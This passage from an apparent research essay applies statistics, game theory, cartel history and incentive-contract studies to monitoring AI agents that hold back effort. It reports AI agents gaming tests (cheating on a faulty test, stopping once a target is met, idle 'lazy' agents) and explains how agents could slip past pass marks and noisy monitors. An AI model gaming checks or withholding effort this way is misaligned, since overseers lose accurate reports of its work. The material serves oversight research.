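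These figures assume that the judge's mistakes don't depend on what the agent does. An agent that skips the unusual inputs but writes a thorough-looking review may get the same score as before. In that case, a larger sample only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points to work on calibrating imperfect AI judges. Calibration needs some cases where the right answer is known, such as code where the overseer has planted bugs.

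### Why most alarms may be false

Most of a test's alarms can be false even if it has a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 agents hold back. The test flags 9 of them, along with about 50 of the 990 honest agents, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. If 200 agents hold back, the same test flags 180 of them and 40 honest ones, so about 82% of the flags are correct. The probability that a flagged agent held back therefore depends on the base rate, the share of all agents that hold back, which overseers may not know.

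A stricter threshold helps but requires more data. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping 90% power against a 10-point drop takes about 306 tasks per agent instead of 137. In the first example, the test would then flag 9 agents that held back and about 1 that didn't. Another option is to retest flagged agents on new tasks. If the two tests are independent, about 8 of the agents that held back and 2 or 3 honest ones fail both. But an honest agent that failed because its tasks were unusually hard may well fail again if it keeps getting the same kind of work.

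The same problem arises when an overseer compares many pairs of agents and reports only the most suspicious differences. *evalci* corrects for this by counting every comparison, including unreported ones.

### From a shortfall to intent

Even a correct alarm shows only that the results are worse than they should be. In nuclear accounting, a missing amount can come from measurement errors or accidental losses, and Avenhaus describes an alarm as the first of several levels of action before inspectors conclude that anyone diverted material. In 1985, Avenhaus and colleagues noted that no generally accepted follow-up procedures existed. Detecting an AI agent's shortfall likewise doesn't settle how its partners should respond.

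To test whether an agent held back deliberately, an overseer can vary something that should matter only to an agent that holds back. For example, the overseer could choose at random which tasks to check closely and tell the agent which ones. If the agent does worse on the unchecked tasks, harder tasks can't explain it, because the overseer chose them at random. But both success rates are now estimates, so detecting a 2-point difference takes about 6,900 tasks of each kind.

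Such a difference would be good evidence of partial defection, but not of planning, because a trained habit could produce the same pattern. An agent that held back equally on every task would show no difference.

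## When to punish on noisy evidence

Partners rarely have the hundreds or thousands of results needed to detect a small cut reliably. They can still respond to each bad result, even though it may be bad luck. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, because the agents see only a noisy sign of what the others did. Punishing on such evidence can deter cuts too small to detect reliably, but it sometimes hurts agents that did nothing wrong.

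### The Green and Porter mechanism

The standard model comes from the study of cartels. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) assumes that each firm has agreed to restrict its output but sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm secretly produced more than its share or that demand was weak.

The firms therefore agree on a trigger price, a kind of trigger threshold (the observed result below which punishment starts). While the price stays at or above the threshold, every firm keeps to its restricted output. If the price falls below it, all the firms switch to the higher output they would choose without a cartel. They produce at that level for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does, and then return to the restricted output.

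A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more right away. It also makes the price slightly more likely to fall below the threshold, which would trigger punishment and mean low profits for everyone. At the agreed output, the immediate gain from producing one more unit must equal the added probability of punishment times the loss that punishment would bring.

When this condition holds, no firm cheats, but weak demand still sometimes triggers punishment. The firms know that weak demand caused the low price, but they punish anyway because each would gain by producing more if they ignored low prices.

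In a numerical example by Green and Porter, the price falls below the threshold in 2.5% of normal weeks, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The firms cooperate for 40 weeks on average between punishments, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing even though nobody cheats. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

A team of AI agents could use the same rule if it saw only a joint result, such as the number of bugs users report each week. After a bad week, the agents would stop reviewing each other's code carefully for a while.

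### How large the punishment has to be

Suppose that a team's result varies around its normal level with a standard deviation of 10, following a normal distribution. Each unit of effort that an agent withholds saves it 1 and lowers the expected result by 1. A punishment costs each agent L. Withholding a little does not pay if

(rise in the probability of punishment per unit withheld) × L ≥ saving per unit.

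With a threshold k standard deviations below the normal result, the first unit raises the probability by φ(k)/10, where φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k. The punishment must therefore be at least 10/φ(k). Since φ(1) is 0.242 and φ(2) is 0.054, the minimum punishment is 41 for a threshold one deviation below normal and 185 for one two deviations below.

| Threshold, in deviations below normal | False alarms per round | Punishment needed | Expected cost of false alarms per round |
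|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 16% | 41 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 185 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2,256 | 3.0 |

Setting a lower threshold for punishment requires harsher punishments but harms honest agents less overall, because very low results are better evidence of cheating. Withholding one unit makes a result at least one standard deviation below normal about 16% more likely, and a result at least two standard deviations below normal about 26% more likely.

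With the error rates used above, a test would need about 860 rounds to detect an agent that withheld one unit every round. The trigger still makes withholding that unit unprofitable from the first round, because deterrence only requires that withholding raise the chance of punishment enough to cancel the saving.

However, the punishment cannot exceed what cooperation is worth. If agents punish by ceasing to cooperate, none of them can lose more than future cooperation would have brought. Let S be what cooperation is worth to each agent per round before false alarms, and δ the discount factor. Even ending cooperation for ever is a large enough punishment only if

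S ≥ expected cost of false alarms + L(1 − δ)/δ.

With δ = 0.9, S must be at least 11.1 for the one-deviation threshold to work and 24.8 for the two-deviation threshold. If cooperation is worth 20 a round, the team therefore has to use the one-deviation threshold and accept its higher rate of false alarms. If cooperation is worth 30, both thresholds work. The team then suspends cooperation after each alarm for just over two rounds with the one-deviation threshold and about 15 rounds with the two-deviation threshold. Allowing for false alarms, cooperation is worth an average of 23.4 a round with the one-deviation threshold and 25.8 with the two-deviation threshold.

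A punishment just large enough to deter small cuts may not deter very large ones. If the threshold is one standard deviation below normal and the punishment is 41, an agent that withholds 35 units saves slightly more than it expects to lose. The team can prevent this by adding a harsher punishment for results more than three standard deviations below normal, which honest agents produce about once in 740 rounds.

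Agents may also do best by aiming for slightly less than full cooperation. Green and Porter note that the most profitable cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal periods to punish less. In the investment game, if both agents aim for 1.4 instead of the optimal 1.5, each loses only 0.4% of its payoff. An agent then saves 7% less by withholding a little more. If the observed result depends on the total invested, the punishment needed to prevent this also falls by 7%.

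### Why faster reactions can hurt

Reacting faster helps players cooperate when they see each other's actions, as in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, but it can make cooperation harder when they see only noisy results. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting results to them sooner. Under imperfect monitoring, more patience always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder if the players are already patient.

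In the example above, suppose the agents can see results and adjust their effort 100 times per round. The noise in each short period then has a standard deviation of 1 (10/√100). If the largest possible punishment is still 185, the team can set the threshold for each period 2.93 deviations below normal, which gives a false-alarm rate of only 0.17%. But with 100 tests per round, the expected loss from false alarms rises from 4.2 to 31, so even cooperation that gains 30 a round is no longer worthwhile. With ten tests per round, the loss is about 11.

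The agents can't solve this by agreeing to ignore the early results and judge only the total. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why such an agreement breaks down in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. Each player can ease off after a good start, because punishment is then unlikely, but has a reason to work harder after a bad start to avoid it. Each player therefore expects the other to help make up a shortfall and holds back from the beginning.

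"Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production" (Sannikov and Skrzypacz 2007) proves that cooperation between two firms disappears as their reaction times approach zero, if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and depends only on the firms' total output. In the paper's numerical example, firms that can change output 100 times a year earn at most 1.5% more than they would without a cartel, while full collusion would earn them 12.5% more. The same reasoning applies to partners who contribute effort to a joint project.

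Payments between the players don't help. If B pays A whenever the joint result is poor, B has a reason to work harder, but A has a reason to make the result worse.

If carelessness sometimes causes a crash, players can reserve punishment for crashes, and some cooperation survives however fast they react. If careful work instead produces occasional breakthroughs, players would have to punish each other whenever a period passed without one. When periods are very short, that would be nearly every period, even with full effort.

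According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, a cartel of firms producing lysine, an amino acid, first tried to keep the price at a target, but its members could not tell who was responsible when the price fell. The cartel solved this problem when its trade association began collecting each firm's output figures every month, and firms that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. A team of AI agents could similarly keep a log for each agent and judge the logs at fixed intervals instead of reacting to every change in a shared score.

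Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012), in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested how reaction speed affects cooperation with 96 participants. In each period, both members of a pair produced either 3 units (cooperation) or 4 (defection), and saw only a price that depended on their total output and on chance. They could change their output every period, every second period or every third period. With the payoffs used, players could in theory sustain cooperation only if they could change output every second period.

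| Periods between changes | Average cooperation | Trend over seven games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | falling |
| 2 | 25.4% | no significant trend |
| 3 | 20.5% | falling |

The differences in average cooperation are not statistically significant. In the early games, the fastest version had the most cooperation, as if players could see each other's actions. By the last games, the version with changes every second period was ahead, but its lead over the fastest version was not significant either. The trends fit the theory and suggest that people need experience before the harm from fast reactions appears. But the experiment provides limited support because it had only four independent groups per version.

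### Detectability and patience

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a general limit on what any system of rewards and punishments can achieve with noisy evidence. They measure the detectability of a deviation by how much it changes the probabilities of the possible signals. If a signal has probability p when a player cooperates and p′ when it deviates, detectability is the sum over all signals of

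(p − p′)²/p.

Statisticians call this the chi-squared divergence. It is 0.1²/0.8 + 0.1²/0.2 = 0.0625 for an agent whose success rate on a task falls from 80% to 70%, and 0.0025 if the rate falls only to 78%.

In any equilibrium, a player's average gain from a deviation can be no larger than

√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff).

No pattern of future rewards and punishments can deter a deviation whose gain exceeds a certain limit. With δ = 0.99 and one task per round, this limit is about 2.5 standard deviations of the agent's payoff for the 10-point drop and 0.5 for the 2-point drop. Detectability is proportional to the square of the cut, and the limit is proportional to the square root of detectability, so a cut one-fifth as large has a limit one-fifth as high. Small cuts are therefore no harder to deter than large ones if the savings are proportional to the size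 of the cut. They are harder to deter when dropping the last bit of effort saves the most, as in the investment game.

Cooperation is impossible when detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, which measures the players' impatience. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that cooperation is possible when detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, provided that everyone sees the same signals, each player's actions produce a separate signal, and no signal is too rare.

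When periods are shorter, each one gives players less evidence of defection, but players also discount the future less from one period to the next. The evidence and the discounting shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays about the same. Whether players who act this often can cooperate then depends on details, such as whether they can tell from the signals who held back.

Large groups need more information to sustain cooperation. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) find that when chance affects each player separately, cooperation is impossible if the information the monitoring system can carry per player is much smaller than the discount rate. If a team of agents grows from 10 to 1,000 while its members still see only one weekly score, each agent's share of that information falls to a hundredth of what it was.

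### How the Sugar Institute dealt with cheating

In December 1927, 14 firms with nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States formed a trade association called the Sugar Institute. It operated until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936. Louis Placé, a vice president of one of the refineries, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings in 1929 and 1930. His notes are a rare record of how a cartel responded to suspected cheating.

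The Institute required firms to announce their prices openly but did not set prices or market shares. It also banned many practices that could hide a discount. For example, a refiner could secretly favour a customer by selling good sugar as damaged, so members had to report the quantity, location, price and reason for every sale of damaged sugar. Sannikov and Skrzypacz mention the sugar cartel as one that limited its members' flexibility through strict contract rules and secret investigations.

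Firms still cheated. One overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours "free" for certain customers. Another accepted a contract with 42 days for delivery when the limit was 30. In Green and Porter's model, no firm cheats and every alarm leads to a price war. The refiners usually responded much more mildly. When the Institute discovered a single violation, the firm admitted it, tried to justify it or blamed a broker, and then stopped, and the matter usually went no further.

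If a violation was open or went on for a long time, other firms generally copied it. When one refiner lowered its rail charges to the cheaper barge rate, the others did the same. When some refiners stopped enforcing delivery deadlines, Placé's firm threatened to stop too, and then did. Firms threatened to abandon the rules entirely only in the South, where cheating was widespread and took many forms.

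The weekly meetings helped the refiners find out what had happened before they retaliated. In one case, a refiner accused another of cutting its price by loading barges without charge, but the dispute turned out to be about whether "free on board" included the cost of loading. In another case, an investigator found an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale. Placé examined it and concluded that it was only part of the accused firm's bookkeeping, and the members learned that the accusation had probably been a mistake.

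The refiners also had market-share figures, a noisy sign of cheating like the ones in the theory, but they rarely used these figures. Placé's notes on nearly a hundred meetings contain only four discussions that connect changes in a firm's sales with cheating or compensation.

The cartel at least partly succeeded. The refiners' profit margin as a share of the price more than doubled when the Institute began. The increase does not show that mild retaliation was the best policy, since the threat of a complete breakdown may have restrained firms. Harsh punishment would also have been hard to organise, because the refiners relied on brokers who earned a commission on every sale and could not easily switch between two sets of rules.

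The record also doesn't refute Green and Porter's model, in which firms can't investigate and accept some undeserved punishment so that nobody cheats. The refiners were instead willing to let some cheating go unpunished to protect the innocent. Matching the penalty to the violation can also deter too little. If partners discover only one price cut in four, a penalty equal to the gain from one cut takes back, on average, only a quarter of what the cheater gained. This may be one reason the refiners kept finding new violations.

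### Harsh triggers, graded penalties and tolerated slack

If agents see only a noisy joint result and know how noisy it is, punishments should in theory be harsh and rare. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that imposing the harshest available punishment below a cutoff, and none above it, deters a given cut with the smallest expected loss. A graded penalty can also deter cuts, for instance if each agent loses 2 for every unit by which the result falls below normal. Half of all honest results are below normal, so withholding a unit raises an agent's expected penalty by 1. But honest agents lose 8.0 a round under this penalty, more than under either trigger, because it also punishes small shortfalls that are weak evidence of cheating.

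This ranking changes if the team underestimates the noise. The table shows the results when the true standard deviation is 15 but the team chose its rules assuming it was 10.

| Rule | Cost to honest agents, noise of 10 | Cost to honest agents, noise of 15 | Expected penalty for withholding one unit, noise of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment of 41 if the result is 10 below normal | 6.6 | 10.4 | 0.9 |
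| Punishment of 185 if the result is 20 below normal | 4.2 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Penalty of 2 per unit below normal | 8.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The harshest rule goes from causing the smallest losses to causing the largest because false alarms become four times as common. The milder trigger no longer quite deters small cuts, but the graded penalty still does, since half of all honest results remain below normal. New teams of AI agents will often have little data on how much their results vary, so they should probably avoid very harsh triggers at first.

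If the team can check what each agent did, an alarm can start a review instead of a punishment. Suppose the team reviews its logs whenever the result is at least one deviation below normal. The review finds a missing unit half the time and wrongly blames an honest agent for one 5% of the time. A penalty of about 12 per missing unit then deters small cuts and replaces the punishment of 41 for everyone. An honest agent loses only about 0.1 a round to wrongful penalties. Reviews reduce payoffs less than the trigger at two deviations does, as long as each review takes less than about 26 from an agent's payoff. The penalty should grow with the number of missing units, because a fixed penalty of 12 would not deter an agent from withholding 20 units.

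Sometimes agents can see a shortfall but not the reason for it. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) studies players who observe each other's actions but not the circumstances behind them. Very patient players forgive an apparently uncooperative action, because the other player may have had a good reason, but they count these actions and start to punish if the number becomes suspiciously high. The sugar refiners similarly let single incidents pass and responded to repeated ones.

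Suppose a reviewer has a good reason to skip a test on 5% of its tasks. If its partner tolerates up to 10 skipped tests in 100, the partner will wrongly punish an honest reviewer only about 1% of the time, but a reviewer that knows the limit can skip five more tests than it needs to. Over 1,000 tasks, a limit of 66 gives about the same rate of false alarms and allows only 16 unnecessary skips, or 1.6% of the tasks instead of 5%. However, with the longer count, the partner may take much longer to respond to a reviewer that skips far too many tests.

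Some experimental evidence supports leniency. Bigoni and colleagues cite a study by Fudenberg and co-workers of repeated games in which errors sometimes changed the players' choices. Successful strategies did not punish the first deviation, and they returned to cooperation after a short punishment.

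## Pass marks, bonuses and sliding scales

Partners who punish each other react to results, but often an outsider pays for or assigns the work and can decide in advance how rewards will depend on results. The outsider can reward every unit of work, as a piece rate does, or only work that reaches a pass mark.

### Sharing a team's output

When team members share what they produce, each bears the full burden of its own effort but gets only part of the result. Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, after Bengt Holmström's article *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

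Suppose that each of four agents can work up to 10 hours, and each hour adds 1 to the team's output. Working a hours lowers an agent's payoff by a²/20, so the first hour lowers it by almost nothing and the tenth by about 1. The team does best when everyone works 10 hours. Output is then 40, and with equal shares each agent ends with 10 − 5 = 5.

With equal shares, an agent gets only a quarter of whatever it adds. It stops working after 2.5 hours, when the burden of a little more effort, a/10, reaches 1/4. If all four do this, output is 10 and each ends with about 2.2. In a team of n agents, each works 10/n hours. Agents in the public goods game contribute nothing because every hour is the same burden to them. Here the early hours are a light burden, so the four agents settle at a cooperation level of 0.25.

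Dividing the output differently doesn't solve the problem. Border (2004) proves in *Moral hazard in teams* that no rule that always pays out exactly what the team produced can sustain the best level of effort. At full effort, an agent that lowers output by one small unit saves about one unit of cost, so its pay must fall by at least one unit to deter it. Nobody can see who held back, so all four agents must lose at least one unit of pay each. Total pay would then have to fall by at least four units when output fell by only one, but the rule requires total pay to equal output.

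### Paying only when the team meets its target

The team can escape this problem if somebody outside it keeps the output when it falls short of a target. Suppose each agent receives 10 if output reaches 40 and nothing otherwise. An agent that works half an hour less saves about 0.5 and loses 10, so its best choice is to work fully as long as the others do. The outsider is called a budget breaker, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) gives this role as one reason for firms to have outside owners. However, the rule doesn't guarantee effort, because an agent that expects its partners to do nothing can't reach 40 alone and so does nothing either.

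The rule works because even a tiny cut in effort is certain to make the agents miss the target. According to *Joint Production by Many Agents*, a set of lecture slides, shirking returns if output also depends on chance or if the agents don't know exactly what the target is.

Suppose that output in the example varies randomly around the total hours worked, and that the agents can never receive more than they produced. If the standard deviation is 2, a target of 38 that gives each agent 9.5 still makes full effort worthwhile, although bad luck makes the team miss it 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5, no target makes full effort worthwhile. With a target of 40, an agent's last hour costs it about 1 but raises the chance of success by at most 8 percentage points, which is worth 0.8. A lower target doesn't solve this, because it also lowers what the team can receive. If all four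 agents behave alike, no target gets more than about 1.5 hours from each, less than the 2.5 they would work for equal shares of the output.

Large fines for very poor results could restore effort, but only if agents have enough to lose. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, finds that the all-or-nothing rule doesn't generally produce the best effort when agents dislike risk. Rasmusen proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes every agent but one when output is low. The spared agent can collect what the others lose, so the contract needs no outsider.

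Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. *Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* examines a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams, and attributes two-thirds of the scheme's inefficiency to incentives and free riding and the rest to the form of the bonus.

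### Why sliding scales are harder to game

Another weakness of a pass mark is that an agent that can follow its own progress may delay work that would no longer affect whether it passes. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who has already met the target, or is too far behind to meet it, may push sales into the next month to get a head start on the next bonus.

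The same happens with an agent that has ten tasks left and needs a certain number of successes to earn a bonus. It succeeds on 80% of tasks at full effort and 70% with less effort.

| Successes still needed | Chance of bonus, full effort | Chance of bonus, less effort | Gain from full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |
| 8 | 67.8% | 38.3% | 29.5 points |
| 10 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 7.9 points |

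Full effort brings one more success on average in every row, but the bonus rewards it strongly only in the middle row. An overseer who watched this agent only when it was close to the mark would overestimate its usual effort.

With a fixed reward per success, the agent has the same incentive on every task. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under certain assumptions, this is the best possible scheme for an agent that can adjust its effort as results come in. Total pay is then a straight line. The share of each extra unit's value that the agent should receive is

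1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of its results, and c″ is how quickly its marginal cost of effort rises. With the costs used above, c″ is 0.1. If r is also 0.1 and the standard deviation is 10, the agent should receive half the value of each extra hour, and it works 5 hours instead of 10. A sliding scale thus removes the reason to stop at a particular mark, but a cautious agent still holds back throughout. If the agent doesn't mind risk, its share can be 1, and the employer can charge it a fixed fee for the job. Both versions require a measure of each agent's own output, which a team with only a joint result doesn't have.

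Holmström describes shifting sales around bonus dates as common, citing studies by Healy (1985) and Oyer (1998). There is also good evidence that piece rates raise measured output. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Lazear's study of an auto glass company, where output per worker rose by 44% after the company switched from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the increase came from the average worker's response to the incentive, and the rest came from more productive people choosing to work there.

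### Work that nobody measures

Pass marks and sliding scales both reward only what somebody measures. Suppose a code reviewer divides 10 hours between running tests, which its overseer can count, and looking for unusual inputs, which nobody counts. If the two kinds of work are equally tiring, even a small reward per test gives the reviewer a reason to spend all 10 hours running tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), use this problem to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. An employer can encourage unmeasured work by paying less for the measured kind. If the two kinds of work compete directly for time and one can't be measured at all, the employer does best to reward neither.

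Weakening the reward for a measured task shifts effort to an unmeasured one only if the agent does some work without a reward. The lecture slides also consider an agent that would be idle if it weren't working on the measured task. Weakening this agent's reward lowers its effort on the measured task and adds none to the unmeasured one. An AI agent that follows its instructions fairly well may be closer to the agent that works without a reward, but one whose training penalized computing time could be closer to the idle one.

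The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also cites a field experiment in Chinese factories in which a piece-rate bonus increased output but lowered quality. In another experiment, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing students for the test, but there was little evidence that they otherwise taught more or better.

Strong pressure to meet a target can lead to fraud. At Wells Fargo, where managers' performance was measured daily, some branch managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. Holmström reports that these accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test, and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. These people did extra work to fake a result, which differs from partial defection, so a test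 for missing effort might not catch it.

### Thresholds in the laboratory

A threshold can also come from the task itself, as with the step-level goods described earlier. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, gave each member of a ten-person group 10 tokens per round. Everyone received the same reward if the group contributed enough; otherwise, contributors usually lost what they had given. In some sessions people could give any amount, while in others they had to give all 10 tokens or none.

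The table shows average group contributions when the threshold was 50 tokens and there were no refunds. Each figure is an average over two or three sessions.

| Reward to each member | Any amount | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 32 | 14 |
| 20 | 39 | 24 |
| 30 | 38 | 18 |
| 40 | 49 | 36 |

Cadsby and Maynes attribute the difference to the lack of an equal solution in the all-or-nothing version. When people can choose how much to give, everyone can give 5 tokens. In the all-or-nothing version, five people have to give everything while the other five give nothing, and nobody decides who gives. In the more successful free-choice sessions, 45% of participants began by giving exactly the equal share.

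The statistical evidence is modest. In a regression on 28 sessions, free choice raised contributions in the last five rounds by about 11 tokens. This effect is significant under the one-sided test that Cadsby and Maynes used, but would narrowly miss significance under the usual two-sided test. Sessions also varied a lot. With free choice and a reward of 30, one group reached the threshold 11 times in 25 rounds, while another reached it only once because two of its members gave almost nothing.

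Refunding contributions after a failure had a larger effect, about 24 tokens, but it also allowed small shortfalls. One group needed 75 tokens, had a refund guarantee and stood to gain little from success. It contributed 72 on average, or 96% of what it needed, and reached the threshold in only 2 of 25 rounds. Without refunds, a group with the same threshold and reward ended up contributing almost nothing. A refund keeps people trying because they lose no tokens when a round fails, but it also means they lose little by giving slightly less than needed.

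Adding a threshold to a task that doesn't have one may do harm. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010) found in a one-shot experiment that imposed thresholds were ineffective at best and often counterproductive, because groups failed to coordinate.

Language-model agents in a similar game also responded to the target. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 played with generous partners in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, they stopped contributing once their group had reached the target. Qwen3-235B sometimes gave nothing in the last round. If it had given 2 units each time and the other players' contributions had stayed the same, 92% of the 323 failed mixed groups that included it would have succeeded.

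### AI agents and automated tests

Automated tests are the usual pass mark for AI agents that write code. An agent can meet the requirement, do only what the tests cover, or cheat.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test. Writing code to pass that test broke the instructions, but agents could comply by failing the test or reporting it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round. The researchers traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which set a pass mark by saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

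It is harder to show that agents stop at "just enough". *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs by a coding model. In about half of them, the first self-test the agent passed was in the same file or module as the task's hidden tests, but 28% of the patches (sets of code changes) in those runs failed the hidden tests. In one of the agent systems studied, however, only 2–6% of runs went from a failing patch at the first passed self-test to a correct one later. Most of the agents that stopped early would therefore have failed anyway, which suggests they lacked ability more than effort.

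Passing patches also often contain unneeded edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts 2,717 of them in 6,724 successful patches, which suggests that agents don't just do the minimum. Ordinary tests can also miss a lot. Removing every edit that the projects' existing tests didn't require would have removed 2,540 needed edits along with the unneeded ones.

Reviewers may miss such gaps. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that long records of an agent's work and confident summaries often hide missing behaviour. A more demanding pass mark can help. When an agent's task is to write tests, the benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) runs those tests again with the code under test disabled. The tests must now fail, so a test that always passes gets no credit. An AI judge also checks whether the tests cover all the required gaps.

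Overseers can also make a pass mark work more like a sliding scale by choosing at random which behaviours to test. Suppose a task has 20 required behaviours. If the agent knows that the tests cover 15 of them, it loses nothing by leaving out the other five. If the overseer instead picks five at random after the agent has finished and requires all of them to work, leaving out one behaviour brings a 25% chance of failing. Leaving out two raises it to 45%, and leaving out five to 81%. The disadvantage is that an honest agent with one accidental bug runs the same 25% risk.

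### Lazy agents in trained teams

Developers can also train several models together on a single reward for the team's result. In Holmström's theory, team members hold back because effort is a burden to them. A trained team can end up with an idle member even if effort is no burden, because every member gets the same reward regardless of what it contributed. If one agent solves the problem while another writes filler, training reinforces both behaviors.

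*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) named this the "lazy agent" problem and linked it to each agent seeing only part of the situation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the problem can start once one agent has learned something useful. A second agent's clumsy experiments then lower the team's reward, so training discourages the second agent from exploring.

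Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a two-agent system for solving mathematics problems, where one agent planned and the other carried out the steps. To measure an agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the next message changed. During training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often copied or summarized the plan. Both agents ran on the same model with different prompts, so a conflict of interest between two separately trained models can't explain the laziness.

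The researchers traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's weight by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn one both end in the right answer, each turn of the shorter one counts twice as much. Conversations in which one agent does little tend to be short, so training favours them. Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers also rewarded influential steps and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. On seven benchmarks, the original pair averaged 52.0%, a single trained agent 55.1%, and the pair with these changes 58.4%.

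A more direct remedy is to reward each agent for what it adds. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases the helping agent's reward on the difference between the team's result and the result when the solving agent works alone. If the solver would have succeeded anyway, the helper earns no credit. In the main comparison, all four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on a set of 500 mathematics problems than they did with a shared reward. For any one model, a gain that small could be due to chance. On other benchmarks the method sometimes did worse, and it needed extra computation.

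Developers may also want some agents to do less. In *s³* (2026), a team earns a reward if at least one agent finds the answer, minus up to a quarter for the text that the team generates. Suppose that four agents each use half their allowance. If one wrote nothing instead, the reward for a success would rise from 0.875 to about 0.906, so its work is worthwhile only if it makes the team at least 3.6% more likely to succeed than the other three would be alone. The deduction doesn't apply to failed teams, because that would reward giving up early.

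Shared rewards don't always produce lazy agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites work on the video game StarCraft in which agents trained on the team's reward alone did as well as those trained with methods that estimate individual contributions. In a hide-and-seek game, a shared reward led to a division of labour. But few developers of language-model teams rely on the shared reward alone. Most either train only the agent that plans the work or estimate what each agent contributed.

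## What studies of human shirking show

The incentive schemes above assume that workers hold back effort whenever they gain more by it than they expect to lose. Research on shirking, which means deliberately putting in less effort than the job calls for, finds that some people do behave this way, but many others shirk much less than they could get away with.

### A call centre that hid its audits

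*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses an experiment at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for charitable donations. The company paid callers more if they obtained more pledges, and paid them before the donors' money arrived, so callers could earn extra by reporting pledges that nobody had made. To limit this, the company phoned back a sample of the supposed donors and deducted bad pledges from the caller's pay. It did not usually punish callers further, because donors sometimes changed their minds, but callers with unusually many bad pledges could lose their jobs.

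Each audit cost as much as the original call, so the company wanted to know how few it needed. At four of its 16 sites, it raised the audit rate from 10% to 25% but told callers about only some of the results, as if it were auditing 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of pledges. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore measure false claims even where callers saw no sign of audits.

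The main measure was the number of suspicious calls, in which the supposed donor denied having pledged, had only wanted information, or had a disconnected number. The table gives the estimates for the four sites, relative to a visible audit rate of 25%. These sites averaged 1.9 suspicious calls per 100 confirmed pledges.

| Audit rate that callers could observe | Extra suspicious calls per 100 confirmed pledges |
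|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.6 |
| 0% | 3.1 |

False claims jumped when audits seemed to stop, but hardly differed between audit rates of 2% and 10%. The estimates for all 16 sites show the same jump when the audit rate seemed to be zero, but also a clear increase at 5%.

The deductions alone can't explain this pattern. A caller caught making a false pledge lost only the credit for that pledge. With 10% audits, callers still kept the credit for nine out of ten false pledges, and with 2% audits, for 49 out of 50. A caller who cared only about that month's pay would have cheated heavily all along. But even with no visible audits, there were probably fewer than five suspicious calls for every 100 confirmed pledges.

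Callers noticed the change within a week or two. Nagin and colleagues calculate that even with a 10% audit rate, someone who made four false claims a week would have a 25% chance of seeing no deductions in a given week. For three such callers, the chance that none had a deduction would be under 2%. Callers could therefore learn much more by comparing notes, as the partners can by pooling their records of an agent's work.

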